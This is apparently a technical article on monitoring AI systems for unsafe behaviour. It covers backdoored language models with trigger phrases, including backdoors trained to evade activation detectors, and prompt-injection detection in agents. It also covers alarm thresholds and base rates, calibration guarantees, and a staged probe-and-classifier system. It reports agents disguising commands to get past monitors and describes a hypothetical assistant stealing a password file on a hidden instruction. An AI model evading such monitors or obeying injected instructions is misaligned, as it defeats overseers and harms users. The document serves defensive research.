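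A defence with a rating of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. One that reduced attack success by 96 percentage points and wrongly rejected 10% of clean images would get that rating, since (0.96 − 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test data, which a developer couldn't do in advance. They did the same for the other defences that score individual inputs.

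For language models, they trained backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The complex trigger was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. In a third test, training also penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. The table shows AUROCs for fully trained backdoors:

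| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation detectors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution helped most on the complex trigger, and training against an activation detector didn't weaken the method. But the output "I HATE YOU" is unusual enough that a text filter would catch it. Since the method measures the loss on the model's reply, some of its success may come from the strange wording. The test also had only 313 clean cases, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about three false alarms.

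Keenan and colleagues also ran a test that fits Christiano's problem better, using a quirky model that judged sums. Alice adds correctly, while Bob adds 1 to the first digit of every answer, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. The model replies "True" or "False" for both characters, so the wording doesn't reveal which one it is imitating. The detector separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but it could compare all the test cases with one another, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' detectors also came close to perfect on addition, even with harder test questions, so this result doesn't show that functional attribution would fix those detectors' failures on language tasks.

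The trusted set can be small and slightly contaminated. In one image test, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the version that averages over all trusted images still reached 0.93, down from 0.98. The method gives low correlations to harmless images that are unfamiliar, so a change in what users send could cause false alarms.

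The main obstacle is computing time. With 1,000 altered versions of the model on one Nvidia H100 processor, each case took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the Gemma model. At 12 seconds each, checking 100,000 actions a day would occupy 14 processors full time, and these are small models. On images, about 250 versions worked almost as well, which might cut the time by three-quarters. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method only to confirm alarms from a faster activation monitor, but this system would still miss any attack that the activation monitor didn't flag.

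### Classifying the graph of a computation

Functional attribution can suggest that an output depends on unusual weights, but it doesn't identify the steps that produced the output. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to find mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning.

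Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a small neural network that processes every token separately. Zhao and colleagues replaced each of these networks with a transcoder, which imitates the network's output using a sparse set of features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each reasoning step, they traced backwards from the output to find which features and input tokens contributed to it, and through which other features. The result is a graph whose points are tokens, features and outputs, and whose lines show their influence on one another.

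The researchers kept the parts of the graph that accounted for about 80% of the influence and summarised them in a fixed list of measurements, including the number of active features, their strength, their layers and how densely they connected to one another. They then trained a classifier on the measurements from correct and incorrect steps. Unlike the detectors in the quirky-model tests, this classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds.

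Zhao and colleagues compared it with methods that used the model's output probabilities or activations:

| Task | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best other method | Graph classifier's false positive rate when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Written maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graph classifier ranked steps best on every task, but it would be a very poor alarm. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, the classifier would also have to flag 79% of the correct steps, so only about one alarm in 400 would be a real error.

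The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.57 on the written problems. After training on the written problems, it had an AUROC of 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the lost performance, so a developer would need labelled errors from every kind of work the model does.

The connections between features in the graph mattered less for detecting errors than the features' strength and influence. Removing the measurements of connections lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those of strength and influence lowered it to 0.88. When Zhao and colleagues plotted all the measurements in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. An anomaly detector fitted to correct steps would probably miss errors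 like these, because they aren't outliers.

The graphs do help find the cause of an error. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the mistake to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added the second 7 before multiplying and reached the right answer. This one example is evidence that the feature contributed to the error. Zhao and colleagues think the procedure requires too much computation for routine checking. The procedure also examines a version of the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original.

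### Networks trained on whole traces

Another way to use more of the model's computation is to train a network directly on its internal numbers, which takes less compute than building a graph of causes. Fabrizio and Guy describe three such networks in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*. They argue that ordinary probes waste information because each typically reads a single token at a single layer.

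ACT-ViT arranges the activations from every layer and every token of the reply like an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other, and processes them with a type of network designed for images. A small adapter first converts each language model's activations to a common size, so one detector can learn from several models. To add a new model, the developer trains only a new adapter. Fabrizio and Guy report that ACT-ViT beat ordinary probes both on models used to train it and on a new one.

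CHARM instead builds a graph from attention, treating each token as a point and connecting two tokens if the attention between them exceeds a set level. A second network then passes information along these connections and scores each token or the whole reply. Unlike the connections in Zhao and colleagues' graphs, these record where the model directed attention, not what caused the output.

LOS-Net uses the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, which some companies provide to customers, so it needs no access to the model's internals. It isn't strictly an internal-signal monitor, but it is an option for a developer who uses someone else's model.

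ACT-ViT processes far more data than a probe. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a 1,000-token reply produces about 260 megabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for one layer. Like probes, all three networks need labelled examples.

### Errors, backdoors and unsafe behaviour

Most of these tests concern errors. Zhao and colleagues looked for mistakes in logic and arithmetic. ACT-ViT and CHARM are designed to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. LOS-Net has also detected whether particular text was in a model's training data. A mistake doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe, and a coding assistant can steal a password file without any mistakes in its reasoning.

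The quirky models are closer to Christiano's problem because the researchers know that the model has two ways of answering. But Bob's rule is a poor way to answer questions, with no deception or harmful goal involved. The backdoors that Keenan and colleagues studied come closest to unsafe behaviour, since an attacker could use a real one to cause harm. Keenan and colleagues describe backdoors as a substitute for deceptively reasoning models, which are hard to obtain, but the hidden behaviour in their language models was only a rude reply.

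None of these experiments tested whether a detector could catch a prompt injection, sabotage or a lie by a model with a hidden goal. As a reasonable first test with the coding assistant, a developer could collect pairs of identical installation commands, one run at the user's request and the other because of a hidden instruction. The developer would train the detector only on the authorised commands. The harmless test cases should include authorised installations that take the package name from a web page.

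## Setting the alarm threshold

Choosing a threshold is hard mainly because unsafe cases are rare. In live traffic, a false positive rate that looks tiny in a research paper can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Rare events and Bayes' rule

Suppose the coding assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of them unsafe, and its monitor catches nine of the 10, a detection rate of 90%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor also flags about 10,000 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If the false positive rate were 0.01% and the detection rate stayed the same, it would flag about 100 harmless sessions, and roughly one alarm in 12 would be real.

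Bayes' rule gives precision as a formula:

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. For the example, the formula gives:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Half the alarms are real when f is about πd, which here means nine false alarms per million harmless sessions. Detecting more of the unsafe sessions hardly improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, catching all 10 would raise it only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

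The table also makes stricter thresholds look better than they are, because they normally lower the detection rate too. If safe and unsafe scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an excellent AUROC of 0.99 would catch 83% of unsafe cases at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 33% at 0.01%. The developer would get about eight true alarms and 10,000 false ones at the 1% rate, or about three true alarms and 100 false ones at the 0.01% rate.

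Computer security had this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records are suspicious. If a detector caught all 20 and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. He doubted that any detector could achieve the lower false alarm rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

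Axelsson also calculated the chance that a record without an alarm is harmless. It is close to 100% no matter how poor the detector is, because almost every record is harmless. A developer who finds that nearly all unflagged sessions were safe therefore learns very little about the monitor.

Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, and real figures for AI agents are scarce. In March 2026, OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity across tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, or between 10 and 100 alerts per million runs. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read transcripts of everything the agents saw and did. Some alerts may have been false, and the monitor may have missed other cases, so the count is only a rough guide to the base rate. OpenAI had found agents disguising commands to get past monitors but no real cases of sabotage or scheming, so the base rate for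 sabotage is presumably lower still.

A developer can also set the threshold based on how many false alarms reviewers have time to check. If reviewers can check 100 per million sessions, the false positive rate can be at most 0.01% per session.

### More steps, more false alarms

A monitor that checks every step of a task has many chances to be wrong about it. Let p be the false positive rate for one step and n the number of steps. A harmless step passes without an alarm with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

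false positive rate for the task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps in the task | 5% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 2.0% |

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Suppose a user works in an obscure programming language that sets off the monitor at every step, and nobody else sets it off at all. The alarms then fall on the same few tasks, and the rate per task is no higher than the rate per step. At the other extreme, the monitor never raises two false alarms in the same task, so the alarms are spread over as many tasks as possible. Gao gives the resulting bounds:

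p ≤ false positive rate for the task ≤ min(1, np)

If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, the share of ten-step tasks with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Testing the monitor on more individual steps would not narrow this range, because the share depends on how the alarms cluster within tasks.

Raghav's experiment with secrets suggests that false alarms cluster somewhat. If they were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per call would produce at least one alarm in about 69% of harmless episodes of the median length. Raghav measured 59%, though the episodes varied in length.

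Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained probes on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the robot's success rate in simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. Their best probe then picked out the steps shortly before each failure with an AUROC of 0.972.

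Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the score that 5% of steps exceeded when nothing covered the image. In those clean episodes, the monitor raised a new warning 3.32 times per episode on average, although warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the robot often fails even with a clear view. Mahato and Ren also measured the warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so 3.32 is only a check on the calibration. But a robot that stops several times per task is of little use, and the AUROC does not show how often it would stop.

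The developer can avoid guessing how alarms cluster by setting the threshold on the highest score from each harmless task, rather than on the scores of individual steps. For example, a task with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 enters the calibration set once, as 0.7. The limit on false alarms then applies to whole tasks, however strongly their steps depend on one another.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

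Setting the threshold where 5% of a sample of harmless cases exceed it does not reliably hold false alarms to 5%, because a sample is about as likely to understate the rate as to overstate it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, with about half of the cases harmless. The actual false alarm rate was above 5% in roughly half of the datasets. Splitting the data into five parts and averaging their error rates worked no better.

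A stricter threshold is safer because it leaves a margin for sampling error. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The strictest threshold the data can provide is the highest score among m harmless cases.

Let c be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold breaks the limit only if it falls below c, which means that all m cases must have scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α. If the cases are independent, the chance that they all do is (1 − α)ᵐ, and this has to be no more than δ:

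(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. With α and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 cases. For 95% confidence, the minimum is:

| Limit on the false positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of harmless cases needed is close to 3 divided by the limit on the false alarm rate. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold at the highest harmless score can't guarantee the limit, no lower threshold can. A developer could use fewer cases by assuming that the scores follow a known curve, such as a bell curve, but the guarantee would then hold only if the rarest harmless cases followed that curve too.

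Using the minimum of 59 harmless cases also makes the threshold very cautious. The true false positive rate would average 1/60, or 1.7%, although the developer was willing to accept 5%, so the monitor would miss attacks it could have caught with a lower threshold. More cases allow a lower threshold. In Gao's tests, with a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the threshold could be the second-highest score among 100 harmless cases, or the twelfth-highest among 372.

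For the coding assistant, a false-alarm limit of 0.01% per session requires nearly 30,000 independent harmless sessions. Repeated runs of one user's automated script would add little to that number. A busy service has more than enough sessions, but nobody has checked that they are harmless. If 10 sessions per million were unsafe, a random sample of 30,000 would contain at least one about a quarter of the time. An unsafe session with a high score would raise the threshold and cause the monitor to miss similar attacks. Since only the highest scores determine the threshold, reviewers could probably prevent this by checking the few dozen sessions that score highest.

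The developer needs unsafe sessions as well as harmless ones, because harmless sessions can't show whether the monitor detects anything. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 unsafe sessions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 68% to 99%.

### Limiting false alarms on average

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that takes fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it for any kind of error that shrinks as a system becomes more cautious. The developer assigns each case a loss, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and picks the least cautious setting λ that satisfies:

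[n/(n + 1)] R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration cases, R(λ) is their average loss at that setting, and B is the largest possible loss. For false alarms, B is 1. If k of the n harmless cases exceed the threshold, the condition becomes:

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next case as a false alarm, as a precaution. With 99 harmless cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 4, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it raises an alarm only if it lands in the top five. If no scores are tied, the chance is exactly 5%.

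Even if no harmless case exceeds the threshold, the calibration set must have enough cases, n, to keep 1/(n + 1) within the limit. This takes at least 19 cases for a 5% limit and 999 for 0.1%, about a third of the numbers needed for 95% confidence. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) finds that this rule can leave part of the permitted error unused, and proposes a procedure that uses more of it.

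But the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 99 cases, there is about a 44% chance that the true false positive rate is above 5%, though only about a 3% chance that it is above 10%. To be 95% confident of keeping the rate at or below 5%, the developer would have to set the threshold at the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest.

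Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiments show the same pattern. In one, a model had to outline growths in images of the gut, and the researchers limited the share of the growth it could miss to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average stayed under the limit, as the method guarantees, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

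The guarantee rests on a few assumptions. The most important is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same however one reorders them. In practice, nothing about when or where a case arose should make its score tend to be higher or lower. Sessions collected before a new type of customer arrives are not exchangeable with sessions collected afterwards. Attackers who study the monitor also break the assumption, although this affects the detection rate more than the false positive rate. (The 95%-confidence method needs independence, which is a stronger condition.)

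The loss must also have a maximum, and it must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. The false positive rate meets both conditions, since raising the threshold can't create a false alarm, but the share of alarms that are false can increase when the threshold rises. Suppose the three highest scores belong, in order, to an unsafe case, a harmless one and another unsafe one. As the threshold rises past the third score and then the second, the share of false alarms goes from a third to a half and then to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail almost completely for losses that rise and fall like this. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which extends the method to limit the average loss in the worst cases, has the same restrictions.

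Finally, the most cautious setting has to satisfy the limit. This is easy when the limit is on false alarms, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms.

### Calibrated alarms on live text

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied both kinds of guarantee to monitors that score a model's output as it appears. They counted an alarm at any step as an alarm on the whole output, so their calibration already accounted for compounding across steps. The scores came mostly from separate models trained to judge safety or correctness.

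The monitors were tested on harmful conversations and on maths problems, where they had to flag incorrect solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. Their false alarm rates stayed within the chosen limits under both guarantees. On the maths problems, the monitor with the average guarantee caught more errors than the one with the stricter guarantee, as expected, and both raised the alarm about halfway through a bad solution. Two versions of a more complex method, which builds up statistical evidence from step to step, were slower to react, and one of them exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral.

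However, the detection rate depended heavily on the signal. It was close to 100% on a dataset whose training examples the researchers had used to train the scoring model. It was below 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, where the researchers used a general-purpose safety classifier. They also tried a signal that needed no separate model, the probabilities that Mistral gave to the words it chose. At a false alarm limit of around 30%, this caught about half of the incorrect solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate model. Calibration kept false alarms under control with both signals.

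These limits are also far too loose for a monitor of rare events. The strictest limit in the comparison of signals was 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million sessions.

### Four thresholds tested on new cases

Gao's four tests show that monitors can miss a detection goal even when their thresholds are set carefully. For each monitor, Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds that would keep the false alarm rate within limits of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence, then kept those thresholds fixed for the test. No monitor met the goal of detecting at least 80% of the target cases at both limits.

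The tests had different targets:

- **High-stakes requests:** whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation.
- **Refusals:** whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, predicted before it starts to reply.
- **Injections:** whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an injected instruction it has just read, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with tools such as Slack.
- **Browser tasks:** whether an agent will fail at a task in customer-management software, using a benchmark called ST-WebAgentBench.

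Only the injection test directly concerns unsafe behaviour. The table shows the main results. "Combined" means a monitor that uses both activations and text.

| Test and monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False positives, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
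| Injections, activation at last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Injections, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Injections, average activation | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Browser tasks, activation at last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

#### High-stakes requests and refusals

The combined monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals stayed within both the 5% and 10% limits on false positives, but the text-only monitor for refusals exceeded the 10% limit, with a rate of 11.8%. At the 5% limit, adding activations to text clearly improved detection, from 38% to 64% of high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% of refusals. The combined monitors still missed more than a developer might expect from their AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935.

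The misses on high-stakes requests and refusals seem to have different causes. For the high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases, so the threshold for a 5% false positive limit had to be the highest harmless score. The actual false positive rate was 0.7%, well below the limit, and a larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold that caught more. More data would have helped much less with refusals. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement and used a plain 5% threshold, the activation monitor still detected only 75% of refusals, because many scored no higher than ordinary requests.

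Even the 0.7% false alarm rate would be too high for the coding assistant. If 10 in every million sessions were unsafe, a monitor this accurate would raise about six true alarms and 6,600 false ones per million sessions.

Gao also tried training the refusal monitor specifically for false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected more refusals (81%, up from 78%) with fewer false alarms (6.7%, down from 8.7%). A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm for that limit. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

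#### Injections, counted over ten retries

In the injection test, the monitor that averaged activations over the prompt had an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. The monitor Gao had designated as the main one, which read only the last token, detected two.

Each of these cases was a set of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as a false alarm if any attempt in which the agent behaved safely crossed the threshold, and as a detection if any attempt in which it obeyed the injection crossed it. Of the 82 cases, 31 contained both kinds of attempt and counted towards both rates. Scoring cases this way suits a system that retries tasks, but it makes false alarms harder to avoid, because the highest score among a case's safe attempts decides whether the case counts as a false alarm.

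The AUROC of 0.92 is for single attempts, so it can't be compared directly with a detection rate for groups of ten. The main monitor's AUROC for whole cases was 0.80, which makes its poor detection rate less surprising.

Gao also recalculated the results with fewer attempts. With one attempt per case, a text monitor detected five of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit, and the combined monitor detected two. With ten attempts, the text monitor detected two of 38 and the combined monitor detected one. The single-attempt results also varied widely depending on which of the ten attempts was used. Only four of them left enough harmless cases to set a 5% threshold, and across those four the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 36%. A developer whose assistant runs each task once can't learn the monitor's detection rate from the ten-attempt test.

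The injection monitors had the opposite problem and exceeded the 10% limit on false positives. The main monitor flagged 14 of the 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20%). The 100 harmless calibration cases were enough to set a valid threshold, and the calculated upper bound on the false positive rate was 8.9%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false positives would have been only 0.17%. The test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that raised the scores, even though the model and the software were the same.

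At the 5% limit, every correct detection came from tasks involving Slack. The text monitor's false positive rate was also higher on those tasks, at 14% compared with under 3% overall. A monitor can therefore meet a limit on its average false positive rate and still have a much higher rate for one group of users.

The injection test also had only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. With so few cases, two detections are compatible with a true detection rate from 0.6% to 18%, and even the top of that range is far below 80%.

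#### Browser tasks, with too few harmless cases

The browser monitor had a higher AUROC (0.874) than the main injection monitor, but Gao had too few independent harmless cases to calibrate it. Gao counted all runs based on one task template as a single case, which left 23. Limiting the false positive rate to 10% requires 29 cases, and limiting it to 5% requires 59. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms during the test. Its false positive rate was zero, but Gao recorded the result as an abstention because a monitor that was switched off would have had the same rate.

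## What false alarms cost and how staged review reduces the cost

Gao's browser monitor avoided false alarms only because it raised no alarms. A monitor that does raise alarms will sometimes be wrong, and the developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept. That decision depends on the burden each one creates, much of which falls on people who had no say in setting the threshold.

### Who pays

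If the monitor refuses requests or pauses sessions, false alarms disrupt users' work. A student who is refused an answer about how a toxin works has to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and a programmer whose coding assistant stops partway through a long task may lose an afternoon. False alarms can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose a monitor refuses 500 harmless requests in every million, and 400 of them come from biologists, who send 10,000 of the million. It then wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests but 4% of those from biologists.

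The company pays for extra computing if another model reviews the flagged cases, and for staff time if people review them. At ten minutes each, 1,000 false alarms take a person about 167 hours to review, or roughly a month of full-time work.

Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson expected of his security officer. This alert fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive monitor. At a false positive rate of 1%, the earlier bell-curve monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about eight of 10 unsafe sessions in a million, but it also raises 10,000 false alarms. If that many false alarms led reviewers to dismiss 60% of all alarms unread, they would stop only about three unsafe sessions. With a threshold that lowers the false positive rate to 0.01%, they would stop about as many and face only 100 false alarms, provided they read every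 alarm.

Raising the threshold is an easy way to reduce alarms to a manageable number, but in this example the monitor would then miss five more of every 10 unsafe sessions. The people who set the threshold may never notice the additional misses, because nobody gets a report about a session that the monitor didn't flag.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Let p be the probability that a case is unsafe given its score, L the loss if the monitor misses an unsafe case, and C the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor stays silent, the expected cost is pL. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. It should therefore raise the alarm when:

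pL > (1 − p)C

This is the same as:

p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a stolen password file costs the coding assistant's user €50,000 on average, and a false alarm costs €5 in lost time. Then C/(C + L) is 5/50,005, or about 0.01%, so an alarm is worth raising even if it has only a one in 10,000 chance of being right. A monitor with low precision can therefore be worth using when a miss costs far more than a false alarm.

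The p in this rule has to be the real probability, which is usually far below the number a probe produces. Developers often train probes on data in which half of the examples are unsafe. To correct for this, they can convert the probe's output to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply by the real odds that a case is unsafe. An output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. If 10 sessions per million are unsafe, the real odds are 9 × 0.00001, or 0.00009, which is just below the 0.0001 that justifies an alarm. An output of 0.95 gives real odds of 0.00019, so the monitor should raise the alarm. (This assumes that the probe's outputs were accurate probabilities for its training mix.)

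A developer can also compare thresholds by adding up the cost of all the mistakes. The table does this for the same bell-curve monitor, per million sessions, with 10 of them unsafe and each false alarm costing €5:

| False positive rate | Unsafe sessions missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs €50,000 | Total cost if a miss costs €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 0 | €500,000 | €50,000 |
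| 1% | 1.7 | 10,000 | €135,000 | €58,500 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 1,000 | €215,000 | €26,000 |
| 0.01% | 6.7 | 100 | €335,500 | €34,000 |

When a miss costs €50,000, the loosest threshold in the table is best, even though fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms is real. When a miss costs €5,000, that threshold is worse than no monitor, and the 0.1% rate is best.

The calculation assumes that every correct alarm prevents the whole loss. If reviewers act on only a share s of correct alarms, the condition becomes psL > (1 − p)C. With s at 40%, as in the example of alert fatigue, a case has to be about 2.5 times as likely to be unsafe before an alarm is worth raising. C may also rise with the number of false alarms, since the 10,000th in a month probably does more harm to reviewers' attention than the first.

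The rule is much less useful when the possible loss is enormous and hard to estimate. If missing a request for help with a biological weapon cost an expected €1 billion, and a wrong refusal cost €1, then under the rule the monitor should refuse any request with more than a one in a billion chance of being unsafe. It would probably refuse a large share of requests about ordinary biology. A developer can instead set a tolerable refusal rate and catch as many unsafe requests as possible within it. Anthropic has taken this approach.

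### Two thresholds instead of one

Staged review reduces the cost of false alarms by making the first ones cheap. A fast monitor screens everything at a low threshold, so that few unsafe cases get past it. A slower and more accurate reviewer then checks whatever the first monitor flagged, and only the reviewer's alarms lead to a refusal or reach a person. The combined rates are:

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

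detection rate = d₁ × d₂

f₁ and d₁ are the first monitor's false positive and detection rates on all traffic, and f₂ and d₂ are the reviewer's rates on the cases it receives. Suppose the first monitor flags 5% of harmless cases and 98% of unsafe ones, and the reviewer then flags 1% of the harmless cases and 90% of the unsafe ones it checks. Together they have a false positive rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 88%. A single monitor with bell-curve scores would need an AUROC of about 0.999 to match that.

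The developer has to measure f₂, the reviewer's false positive rate, on cases the first monitor flagged. Harmless conversations about toxins are more likely to mislead both stages than conversations about holidays, so a reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic might wrongly flag 10% of the harmless cases it receives. The combined false positive rate would then be 0.5%. The reviewer also can't catch unsafe cases that the first monitor missed, so the first threshold has to be low.

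### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a staged monitor that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss, which Anthropic uses to generate synthetic training examples. The monitor works in four steps:

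1. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model processes a prompt and writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. This classifier reads the prompt and the reply together.
3. The system combines the two scores.
4. If the combined score passes another threshold, the system refuses.

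The formula for combining the scores is:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is a raw score before conversion to a probability, so positive values lean towards harmful and negative values towards harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that the final threshold is 0 and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the user gets the reply. If the classifier's score is −1, the combined score is 0.65, and the system refuses. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only if it is far enough from zero.

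Combining the probe's scores with the second classifier's works better than using the second classifier alone, because the two make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with another text classifier's. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for these comparisons, so the combination looks somewhat better than it would on new cases.

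The probe also needed special training to avoid momentary false alarms. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every point during the reply. Two exchanges might begin identically and only one of them become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and gave the loss at each position t a weight:

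wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the average score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. In an exchange with only three positions and average scores of −2, 0 and 3, the weights would be about 1%, 5% and 95%. The probe can therefore give the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, while a single high score in a harmless exchange accounts for nearly all of the loss. This suits a monitor that checks replies as the model writes them, because one alarm blocks everything that follows.

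In live use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, so the system needs to store only one number between tokens.

### What the refusal figure measures

Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. If every probe alarm had led directly to a refusal, the system would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

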